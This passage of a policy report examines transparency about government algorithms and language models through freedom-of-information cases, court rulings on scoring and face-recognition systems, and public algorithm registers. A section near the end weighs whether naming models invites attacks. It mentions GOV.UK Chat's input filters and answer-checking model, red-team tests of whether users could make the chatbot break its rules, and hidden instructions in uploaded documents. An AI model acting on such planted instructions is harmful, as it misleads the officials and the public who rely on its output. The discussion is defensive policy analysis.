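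When Elsbury won, the tribunal put its reasons for finding no causal link in an annex that was to stay confidential for 35 days or until any appeal ended. The published decision shows that HMRC offered no evidence, but it doesn't give HMRC's arguments in detail. In Hurfurt's case, the tribunal ordered that its copies of the closed material be securely destroyed after 35 days unless somebody applied to keep them, so later researchers may be unable to consult them.

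In Spain, by contrast, both sides could question the official behind the main security report at a hearing. The judgments quote the two reports at length, so readers can see that the National Cryptologic Centre was speaking about software in general. If a court had kept the Centre's statement confidential, outsiders would have known only that experts considered disclosure dangerous.

### Delay, cost and missing records

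A request may succeed too late to identify the model in use. Elsbury waited about 20 months for an order that only required HMRC to answer him, and the answer concerned what HMRC had held at the time of his request. Hurfurt's case took almost four years and Civio's seven. Agencies can change models much faster than that, as the US State Department did.

Public bodies also refuse requests for reasons other than the risk of helping attackers. The refusal in the Lotz case of July 2026 was based on cost. Such a refusal reflects the work of finding and sorting records and is not evidence that their contents are dangerous. An agency that kept a current list of its models could answer a question about their names in minutes. In June 2026 the Home Office's refusal over its asylum tools involved confidentiality and the formulation of policy. In the United States, The War Horse, a news organisation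 that covers the military, has sued over Pentagon leaders' use of AI, and the case is still pending.

Poor records were a problem before governments adopted language models. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), the law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 records requests to public bodies in 23 US states about six prediction programs, some of them used in criminal justice and child welfare. Almost no public body provided enough information to show what policy choices the programs contained or how well they worked. Brauneis and Goodman considered suppliers' claims of trade secrecy a smaller obstacle than missing records. Agencies had often never written down what they wanted a program to achieve or how they had tested it, and had not required the supplier to tell them how it was built.

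## Court rulings on decisions made with secret systems

A government that wins a freedom-of-information case can keep its records secret, but it may still have to defend the decisions it makes with them. Someone who loses a job or refugee status can ask a court to set the decision aside, and campaigners can ask it to strike down a whole scheme. The court can do either without releasing the records. Judges seldom use the word "contestability", but they derive a legal requirement for it from older rules: people must be able to answer the evidence against them, officials must give adequate reasons, and laws that intrude on private life must contain safeguards against abuse.

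In five rulings, courts in Europe and North America applied these rules to scoring programs and face recognition. In four of the cases, the people affected already knew the name of the system or its supplier, so the rulings are also evidence of how much knowing a name helps someone challenge a result.

### The Dutch fraud-risk system

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax administration, would ask the social affairs minister to run it for a joint project. They could supply 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) remarks that it is hard to imagine any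 personal data the system could not use.

A foundation that handles data for Dutch municipalities combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. It then checked the files against a risk model, which added points for each suspicious fact, with more for less common ones. If the total passed a cut-off, the foundation restored the names and sent the data to analysts at a government inspectorate, who decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent a "risk report" on each person selected to the bodies that had asked for the project.

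A risk report could stay on file for two years without the knowledge of the person it described. The law required the government to announce each project in the official gazette, but not to tell people that it had used their data or reported them. People could find out by asking, or when an investigator contacted them.

A coalition of civil society groups sued to stop the system, and the main trade union federation joined them. Parliamentary papers on the law gave a few examples of suspicious patterns, such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year, or one person who has several lock-up garages and registers multiple vehicles in a short time. The State gave the court several more, including someone who receives social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples. It withheld the risk model and indicators because citizens could adjust their conduct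 if they knew them. The gaming argument is strongest for this kind of information. Colombia's poverty score showed that people can game a system when they learn the rule itself, rather than just the name of the product that applies it.

But the secrecy also weakened the State's defence. The claimants said that SyRI trawled through citizens' data with self-learning software, while the State said that it compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. The court could not check the State's account because the State had given it no information to verify it. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, the court accepted that SyRI was not yet using self-learning software, but noted that the law would allow this.

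The legal test came from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life if the law authorises it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The interference must meet a pressing social need and strike a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion.

The court accepted much of the State's case. It agreed that the government should use new technology against fraud. By the State's undisputed figures, welfare fraud alone came to at least about €500 million a year. The court also rejected the claimants' argument that the State had to prove SyRI effective before using it.

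The court ruled against the State because the SyRI law did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy. The law did not disclose which facts raised a person's risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. People named in a risk report could therefore hardly defend themselves against it, and people who were not named could not check whether the government had used their data properly. The State had run SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a danger that the model would treat poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. Nobody outside the State could verify its claim that it had validated the model, and no independent body reviewed projects in advance. Each agency judged whether its own data were necessary, but nobody assessed the effect of combining all the data.

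The court objected to the lack of insight into the risk model "or at least" the lack of further legal safeguards to compensate for it. It did not say that such a model must always be public, which suggests that a law requiring independent inspectors to examine the model in confidence might have survived. The court also never decided whether publishing the model would have helped fraudsters, because the scheme failed legal review either way.

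The court declared that the provisions governing SyRI had no binding effect, so the State lost its legal basis for running the system's risk models. The court left in place the more general rule that lets agencies exchange data. It also refused to order the State to release the risk models from two of the projects, saying that the scheme's unlawfulness did not create a duty to publish them and that the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure with its own safeguards.

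### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, which rated him as high risk on all three of its scales. Loomis knew that COMPAS had produced the scores. The judge cited them, among other reasons, when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

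Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treated how the program weighs its factors as a trade secret. Loomis argued that this secrecy violated due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which includes a right to be sentenced on accurate information. Courts had previously ruled for defendants who could not see the reports judges used to sentence them.

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's argument. It reasoned that he had seen the same COMPAS report as the judge and could check the report's 21 questions and answers, such as how often the police had arrested him. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The decision was unanimous, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

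This reasoning works for mistakes in the data but not for mistakes in the formula. Loomis could have pointed out the error if the report had listed twelve arrests instead of two, but he had no way to discover whether the program gave arrests too much weight. The two sides could not even agree whether COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor or only compared men with other men.

The court did restrict how judges use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must warn them that:

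- the company keeps the weights secret;
- scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population;
- its developer did not design it for sentencing.

Loomis himself got no new hearing, because the trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

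Some of these warnings exist because outsiders knew which states and counties used COMPAS. Reviewers in 2007 could not recommend the tool to California's prison department, although a later study there found it reliable. ProPublica, an American news organisation, analysed the scores of 10,000 defendants in a Florida county and found that the tool was far more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as higher risk than it was to do so for white defendants. Northpointe disputed this finding. Knowing the product's name let researchers produce evidence that helped later defendants, but it did not let Loomis test his own score.

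It is less clear how much the warnings help a judge. A judge who is told that a score may be too high for some groups still does not know how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, which she considered a mistake.

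### Teacher ratings that nobody could reproduce

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a secret scoring system from the software company SAS. *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a ruling by the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, explains the method. The program compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the state average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, to get an index. If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.5, her index would be −2. An index below −2 put a teacher in the bottom category. A teacher with −2.01 therefore got a worse rating than one with −1.99, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

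The district made low scores grounds for not renewing a teacher's contract and aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It argued that a score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider. Judge Stephen Smith found this hard to believe given the district's targets.

SAS kept its source code secret from both the district and the teachers. The district admitted that it did not check the scores and that no teacher could reproduce her own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which could change everyone else's scores. A teacher would therefore have needed data about all the others to verify her score, whereas Loomis could at least check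 his own answers.

By law, a public school must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. They could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court ruled in their favour even though they could question the laboratory's director about its methods. Smith held that the teachers were also entitled to test the accuracy of their scores.

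The district replied that the constitution did not allow the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but wrote that protecting those secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. He wrote that if an agency makes such important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The Dutch court later reached much the same result in the SyRI case.

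Smith's ruling left the policy in place. He refused the district's request to dismiss the due-process claim before trial, but rejected the teachers' other claims, including one that the ratings were irrational. He explained that the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools, even ones that produce only marginal results. The two sides then settled. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standards. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

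### Officials who would not say how they matched two faces

A Canadian case is the most similar to the dispute over model names, because the people affected did not know whether officials had used a particular product. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh had obtained refugee status as Somalis. In October 2020 the government applied to cancel that status, alleging that they were really two Kenyans who had entered Canada on study permits. Its evidence included photographs of the two women alongside those of the Kenyan students.

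The women suspected that the border agency had found the match with software from Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. The government said there was no sign of this and that privacy law protected the details of its investigation. The refugee tribunal accepted both points. It reasoned that a law enforcement agency would "certainly not" have used Clearview, because the company had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020. The tribunal found "great similarities" between the photographs and cancelled both women's status.

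In *Barre v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), the Federal Court of Canada set the decision aside. Canadian law required the decision to be reasonable, meaning that its reasoning had to be justified, transparent and intelligible. The tribunal had relied on a provision about information that the national police gather while working for a province, but the government's lawyer conceded that the provision did not apply. Judge Avvy Go added that privacy law does not override a person's right to know the case against her. She also noted that the tribunal never asked when officials had made the comparison, which mattered because Clearview's departure in 2020 did not show what the agency had used before then.

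Go explained that the photographs might be less reliable if software had found the match, because the women had cited research suggesting that such programs more often misidentify women of colour. One study had found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. It tested programs that classify people by gender, not programs that match faces, so its figures do not measure the chance of a false match, but they are still a good reason to ask which program officials used and how well it works. If a human analyst had made the comparison, the tribunal should have established that too, because the government had explained its method in earlier cases.

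Go did not find that the agency had used Clearview, and she did not order it to name any product. She sent the case to a new panel and declined to restore the women's refugee status herself. Besides its error over secrecy, the tribunal had not explained which similarities it saw beyond those it attributed to the women's ethnic background, and it had ignored evidence that one of the students had written to postpone her studies.

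This kind of secrecy continued after the ruling. CILA, an association of Canadian immigration lawyers, reviewed Barre and several related cases, all involving Black people, and accused the government of deliberately withholding information from courts and refugees. CILA is not neutral, since its members represent such clients. But in a later case reported by Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, the border agency told a refugee's lawyer that an investigator had used a "confidential manual investigative technique". This implies that a person made the match, but it gives the refugee no way to question how.

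### The European right to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her, cited trade secrets when she asked how it had reached this result. The information it did give her seemed wrong, since it showed that she had very good credit.

EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. A court in Vienna asked what this meant. Its expert had recommended giving the customer the formula, the value for each factor and a list of other people's scores from the surrounding year, so that she could check the result.

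In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Under this standard, a sentence such as "you would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years" would be better than several pages of code.

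The customer's experience shows that relying on explanations alone is risky, because a company can give a false one. The court held that she could obtain the profile the company had actually used and an explanation of why it differed from the profile she had received.

A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The EU court interpreted EU law and left the court in Vienna to apply it to the customer's case.

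This procedure resembles a closed audit of a single decision. It lets a judge check whether a claimed secret is really sensitive, which the Dutch court could not do with SyRI. But its value depends on how carefully the judge or regulator examines the material. Britain's Information Commissioner, for example, approved redactions in Hurfurt's case that proved unnecessary.

The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency could argue that the right does not apply when an official reads an AI summary and then decides. Many public bodies say they use language models this way.

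### What people needed to contest the result

The people in these cases needed different information, depending on what might have gone wrong.

| Case | What they already knew | What they still needed |
|---|---|---|
| SyRI | The system's name and purpose | Notice of any risk report, the indicators behind it and evidence that they worked |
| Loomis | The product, its developer and his own answers | The weights, the comparison group and error rates for Wisconsin |
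| Houston teachers | The product, its developer and the general method | The code and other teachers' data |
| Barre | The photographs | How officials had matched them, and the error rates of any software |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | The company and an apparently false explanation | The profile it had really used and the reasons for the result |

Knowing the product's name would not have been enough in any of these cases. It would have helped Barre and Hosh most, because they could have looked up how well the software worked on people like them. Loomis and the teachers knew the names and still could not test their scores. For most people, the most useful disclosure is the reasons for their own result, which they can check against the facts. They need the code mainly when the calculation itself may be wrong and nobody independent has checked it. Spain's Supreme Court made a similar point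 when it granted access to the code of the BOSCO electricity subsidy program.

Outsiders can measure a named product's error rates, as they did with COMPAS, but a tool that works in New York may do worse in Wisconsin. An agency's own test results are therefore more informative than general research about the product, if the agency has tested the version it uses.

### Applying the same rules to language models

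None of these rulings concerned a language model. Elsbury's case against the British tax authority did, but it was about access to records, not whether a tax decision was valid. The older rules would still apply to a decision made with a language model, although some would be harder to satisfy.

The EU court suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. With a fixed scoring formula, an agency can change one answer and calculate the new score. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the agency would have to run each version of the file many times and compare the results. It would also need the original model version, prompt and documents. Asking the model to explain its earlier answer would be a poor substitute, because the explanation would be new text that may not describe how the model produced that answer.

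In the air traffic controllers' case, the controllers could not retest samples that no longer existed. An agency similarly cannot rerun a model that its supplier has withdrawn. If the agency does not record which version it used for each decision, even a court with full access to its systems may be unable to reconstruct what happened. A public list of current models would not solve this problem unless the agency also kept dated records.

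Sometimes a person can challenge a decision without knowing anything about the model. Kémy Adé's lawyer, for example, needed only her application to show that the Canadian refusal letter described the wrong job. The department's disclosure that it had used generative AI helped explain the mistake. The model's name would matter more to other applicants, whose letters might contain subtler errors from the same model.

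These rulings do not require agencies to publish the names of their models. An agency could give the name to a judge in confidence, and *Barre* notes that parties who want to withhold evidence often have to show it to the court. This would be enough for many individual cases. But the researchers whose studies led to the warnings about COMPAS were not parties to Loomis's case, and they could study the tool only because they knew who used it.

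## Public registers of government algorithms

Some governments already publish lists of the algorithms they use, and many entries name the product or model. If naming a system were very dangerous, attacks on the listed systems would probably follow. Registers therefore offer something like a natural experiment, because some systems are named and others are not, without a researcher choosing which.

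Registers are a rough experiment in disclosure, because agencies choose what to list and the systems they consider most dangerous to disclose are the least likely to appear. But registers also provide evidence on whether agencies can name their models accurately and keep the names up to date.

### What British public bodies must publish

Britain's register is the most useful for this question because its form includes a field for model names. The government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and at first let each public body decide whether to use it. In February 2024 it made the standard compulsory for central government. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records by May 2025, of which 53 had appeared in the previous twelve months. Voluntary publication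 had therefore produced about six records in more than two years.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires government departments, and agencies that provide public services or regularly deal with the public, to publish records of algorithmic tools. Local councils can choose whether to publish. The duty starts when a body pilots a tool. When the body retires the tool, it should update the record to say so.

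The policy covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect people, including tools that only sort or score cases for an official. One example it gives is a language model that summarises text from the public for officials who then decide. It excludes a civil servant's occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings, a chatbot for internal IT support, and a program that drafts emails or fills in internal forms.

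Whether the rules cover a program depends on how a public body uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text is not covered when an archive uses it, but it is covered when a department uses it to read application forms, because an applicant whose handwriting it misreads could lose out. Some uses are harder to classify. Thomas Elsbury suspected that tax officials used a language model to write to claimants. If they did, HMRC might call the model a drafting aid, while Elsbury would probably say that it influenced decisions.

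The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* tells officials to complete every section of both tiers, so a public body has to name its outside supplier, each model and each version unless it claims an exemption. The supplier section also covers the company's registration number and role. When one company has built its product on another's model, officials should ideally explain which company is responsible for which part.

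Writing a record is a modest burden. According to the guidance to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, most teams need three to five hours once they have the information. A new version of the template in May 2025 made it easier to use for bought-in language models by separating the data used to develop the model, which a department may know little about, from the data the tool uses in operation, which the department controls.

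The same guidance addresses the security argument by advising officials to discuss with security staff which details of a system's architecture to omit, and to publish a team's email address instead of an individual's to make targeted phishing harder. But it calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and says that if the information in a record would put a tool at risk, the tool very probably has vulnerabilities that need attention anyway. The British government's general advice is close to Kerckhoffs's view, though some of its departments have argued the opposite before tribunals.

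### How a department withholds information

The exemptions policy borrows its grounds from freedom-of-information law. An official applies them through a thought experiment:

1. Write a full record for internal use.
2. Imagine that somebody has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.
3. If the department would release everything, publish the whole record.
4. If it would black out some passages, remove them or make them less specific, then publish the rest.
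5. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, publish nothing.

According to the policy, the last outcome should be rare, and vaguer wording is usually better than a blank field. For example, a department might describe the type of data a tool uses without listing each source. The policy includes two sample entries for a withheld field. One explains that details of the datasets could help malicious actors evade a defence tool, and the other reads only "national security".

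Some grounds for refusing a request do not apply to the register. A department cannot refuse because of cost, since it has to write only one record per tool. Nor can it cite personal data, since the records describe tools rather than people. It may cite commercial confidentiality, but with care. The policy says that companies selling algorithms for use on the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency", and that departments should tell them so when inviting bids.

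This procedure's weakness is that nobody argues for the imaginary requester. In Elsbury's case, HMRC argued that it should not even confirm whether it held information about language models. By that reasoning, HMRC would have published no record at all, yet the tribunal found that it had given no evidence of harm. Someone who doubts a redaction in the register can make a real request, but may then have to wait as long as Elsbury did.

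The register's use of freedom-of-information exemptions can also lead to circular reasoning. The ICO records that in another freedom-of-information case, DWP cited the register's policy of not requiring publication of exempt information. That policy cannot show that any particular information is exempt, because it relies on freedom-of-information law to define what is exempt.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a record from December 2025, shows how much a department may withhold. It describes a tool that looks for possible fraud in requests for early benefit payments. DWP withheld 17 fields, including the model's name, version and architecture. It cites section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement, in each field, but does not explain in any of them how the information would help a fraudster.

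Withholding the model's name matters less here than it would for a commercial language model. DWP says no outside company was involved, so the name would probably not help an attacker find a copy to practise on, or a researcher find a copy to test. Just above the withheld name, the record gives the tool's name as the "UC Advances model" and describes it as a supervised binary classifier, a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into two groups.

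The record still contains much that claimants could use. An official reviews every request that the model flags, and claimants can appeal against the official's decision. DWP also gives officials some randomly chosen requests, without telling them which requests the model flagged. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying risky requests. When an official approved a request that the model had flagged, the claimant typically waited one day longer for the money. The record also links to a statistical analysis of whether the model treats groups fairly.

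### Enforcement and missing records

No British statute requires departments to publish these records. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) reproduces a minister's explanation that the government enforces the policy through spending controls. A team that wants money for a covered tool must first commit to publishing a record.

The control is weaker than this suggests. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) tells teams to address the standard only if officials have rated their spending request high for risk and importance, or marked it for control. Even then, a team that answers "no" must explain why, but its request is not automatically rejected. A team that switches on a language model in software it already rents might never need to make a spending request.

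The register has nevertheless grown. *Designing transparency for government AI*, on the OECD's AI policy site, counted 125 records in early 2026. Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* later collected 136 records from 73 public bodies, none of which had published more than six. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a minister's answer from November 2025 gives the total as "over 36", although the government's own digital service had counted 59 six months earlier.

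It is hard to tell how complete the register is. The Government Digital Service reports that by December 2025, departments had published records for all the covered tools they had identified by March of that year. This excludes departments' associated agencies, tools introduced after March, and any tools that nobody identified. The minister who explained the spending controls also said that no single reporting system counts every AI tool in government. Without that total, nobody can work out what share of the tools the 136 records represent.

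The Home Office's two asylum tools are a clear gap in the register. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* reported on 2 June 2026 that neither had a record. The Home Office had fully introduced the policy search tool in July 2025 and the interview summariser in April 2026, after a pilot in which 9% of its summaries were too flawed to use. Open Rights Group campaigns against both tools, but anyone can check whether a record exists. The summariser closely resembles the register policy's example of a covered tool, a language model that summarises people's words for an official who will make a decision.

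The Home Office might consider the tools exempt or outside the rules, or it might be late. An outsider cannot tell from the register, because it contains no sign of records that a department withholds completely.

### Dutch, American, Canadian and European registers

The Dutch register is about ten times as large as the British one. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. The register covers algorithms in general, so the total is a poor guide to the number of language models.

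The Dutch government started the register in 2022 and made its use voluntary. Ministries later committed to listing their high-risk algorithms by the end of 2025. That deadline may have had some effect, as the total rose by 81 between the November and December counts but by only 20 between April and May 2026. The country's data protection regulator has criticised the register as incomplete.

The number of affiliated organisations also overstates how many publish descriptions of their algorithms. Amsterdam had published 69, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, but Maastricht, Deventer and Helmond had joined without publishing any, and Gouda had not joined. A resident of Maastricht who found nothing in the register could not conclude that the city used no algorithms.

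The American federal inventory is larger still, with 3,611 active or planned uses in its latest edition, but agencies typically describe each use in only the single sentence that Sanders and Schneier complained about. The inventory includes questions about vendors, but a vendor may be a contractor that built its product on another company's model. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which are large users of AI and have some of the strongest reasons for secrecy, do not have to take part.

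The inventory also appears only once a year. The State Department moved StateChat from Claude to GPT-4.1 in early 2026, and even an inventory that named the model could not have shown the change until its next edition. Canada published its first federal register, with about 400 systems, in November 2025, and Brazil has a separate catalogue of AI in its courts.

The European Union requires registration by law. Its AI Act of 2024 provides for a public database of "high-risk" systems, including AI for assessing claims to welfare benefits. A company must register such a system before selling it. A public body that uses the system must register that use and summarise its assessments of the risks to fundamental rights and data protection.

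The EU's form has fields for the provider, the system's trade name and a short description of how it works, but no separate field for the general-purpose model it uses. A benefits assistant built on GPT-5.2 could therefore be listed under only its brand name, and a reader who searched the register after hearing of a fault in GPT-5.2 would not find it.

Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a part of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see. This resembles a closed audit, except that registering a system does not mean anyone inspects it. An EU country that used a tool like the Home Office's interview summariser would probably have to register it, but asylum seekers could not look it up. Amendments in 2026 postponed the registration duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, so the database cannot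 yet provide evidence about the effects of disclosure.

### Six British records of language-model tools

British records of language-model tools show what agencies write when a form asks for the model's name and version. The Public Sector Fraud Authority's record, described earlier, names GPT-5.2. Five other records cover the following tools:

- DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a chatbot that answers the public's questions from the government's website.
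- The Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes a writing tool for government press and communications staff.
- DSIT's *Consult* describes a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations by theme.
- HM Treasury's *HERMeS (HMT's Excerpt Retrieval Messaging System)* describes a chatbot that searches the Treasury's documents for its staff.
- DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot* describes a prototype that answers staff questions about personnel rules.

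All six records name the model. They differ in how precisely they identify the version:

| Tool | Model | Version information | Latest date on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat | Claude Sonnet 4 | Full identifier with the date of the build | 7 October 2025 |
| Assist | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Release number | 27 October 2025 |
| Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator | GPT-5.2 | Release number | May 2026 |
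| Consult | GPT-4o | Version of the connection to the model | 14 May 2025 |
| HERMeS | GPT-4o | "4o" | 3 June 2025 |
| Ask Ops Chatbot | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Release number | Not established |

Only the record for GOV.UK Chat identifies an exact build. OpenAI has released several builds of GPT-4o, so "4o" alone does not specify which one is in use. The entry for Consult does not give the model's version. Its version field contains a date, 1 February 2024, labelled as the version of the programming interface the tool uses to reach the model. The date cannot be the model's own version, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024.

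This is a small, non-random sample from one country. It shows that agencies can name their models, but not how often they do. It also overrepresents willing agencies. Assist, HERMeS and the Ask Ops Chatbot serve only staff and seem to fall outside the compulsory rules, so their owners probably published voluntarily. Departments that thought naming the model was too dangerous would not have volunteered.

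By December 2026 the records for Consult and HERMeS were about a year and a half old, and OpenAI had released many newer models since. The Treasury may still use GPT-4o, or it may have changed models without updating the record, and readers cannot tell which. GOV.UK Chat's record describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which the department planned to remove access. The record does not show whether the test has ended or what followed.

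The Cabinet Office has shown with Assist that an agency can keep its record more current, updating it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 four weeks after Anthropic released the model. But the current version does not name the previous model or give the date of the change. Anyone checking which model helped draft a press release in August 2025 would have to find an old copy of the record.

The supplier fields are less reliable than the model fields. Consult and HERMeS are both recorded as having no external supplier, although both use OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service. The record for Assist lists four small software companies as suppliers and mentions Anthropic only outside the supplier fields. GOV.UK Chat's record does list Anthropic as a supplier. Officials may have understood "supplier" to mean a company that helped build the tool.

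If a serious fault were found in GPT-4o, someone who searched the supplier fields for OpenAI would miss both Consult and HERMeS. Tesseract's collection lets people search all 136 records together, but it organises them by public body, tool, description and date, not by model. A researcher would have to read the technical section of each record to list every office that uses a particular model.

**Test results.** The Treasury's record lists OpenAI's published scores for GPT-4o, such as 88.7% on a test of general knowledge. These scores do not measure how often HERMeS finds the right Treasury document. According to the record, staff have regularly assessed the tool's answers, but the record does not include the results.

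The record for Consult is much more informative, because it gives test results that no outsider could have obtained from the model's name, GPT-4o. Two policy advisers and the tool each assigned themes to responses from a real consultation, and a senior adviser decided the correct answers. The tool matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, and the two advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. The two advisers agreed with each other only 62% of the time, which suggests that the task is partly a matter of judgment.

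### Looking for attacks that began with a register

GOV.UK Chat's record gives an attacker much more than a name. It discloses that the system rejects questions containing what looks like an email address, phone number or payment card number, and that a language model checks each answer before the user sees it. It also names the cloud services involved. According to the record, Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether users could make the chatbot break its rules. The testers found it resilient overall but said that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

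Nobody appears to have publicly traced an attack on this chatbot, or any other government AI system, to a register entry. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, because somebody would probably have noticed if publishing a model's name regularly led to conspicuous attacks soon afterwards.

The absence of known cases is much weaker evidence about quiet attacks. An agency may not notice that someone has manipulated a summary, or may notice and not tell the public. Attackers rarely explain where they learned which model to practise on, so even a well-investigated attack might never be connected with the register.

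Suppose 100 register entries have each named a language model for a year, and no attack has come to light. If every attack that used an entry became public, an attack rate above about 3% per entry per year would be unlikely, because at 3% the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. But if only one in ten such attacks became public and was traced to the register, the same result would be compatible with a rate of up to 30%. Both the number of entries and the one-in-ten share are invented. Nobody knows the real share, which is the main reason the absence of known attacks is such weak evidence that attacks are rare.

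The systems in the registers are also not typical targets. A fraudster gains nothing by manipulating a tool that searches Treasury guidance. Manipulating DWP's tools would be more profitable, but DWP withheld its model's name. The lack of reported attacks is therefore stronger evidence about the risk of naming the models behind staff chatbots than about the risk of naming those behind benefit checks.

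Agencies could run a better test with information they already hold. GOV.UK Chat stores users' questions for twelve months, and its administrators have a system that highlights malicious use. The department could count malicious attempts per thousand questions before and after a record names a new model. British agencies have published their records at different times, so researchers could compare agencies that had just published with others that had not, which would help separate the effect of a record from a general rise in attacks. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, the officials in charge of the British standard are already studying how to balance transparency against cyber threats. They would be well placed to organise such a comparison.

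Such a study would work best for public chatbots, because attackers use them directly and leave a log. It would be less useful for a tool that reads uploaded documents, unless the agency searched the documents for hidden instructions. It would also miss attackers who practised privately and succeeded on their first attempt.

### What suppliers tell governments

An agency cannot publish what its supplier has not told it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form that American state and local governments use to question suppliers of AI. The GovAI Coalition, an association of more than 600 public bodies, created the form, which has 23 open-ended questions about a system's purpose, data, testing and oversight. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable list.

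The researchers interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies, and examined 39 completed forms. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a published scale, where 1 meant that the supplier had disclosed little or no relevant information.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. They disclosed much less about training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested its product on publicly available data, so a buyer could not repeat the test or compare two products fairly.

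This is partly because suppliers and governments want different things from the form. Many public officials hoped it would help them judge a product's quality and risks. Suppliers often treated it as advertising, since a potential customer might see it before anything else about the product. When asked about performance, one supplier answered that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. That figure may interest a buyer, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports are wrong.

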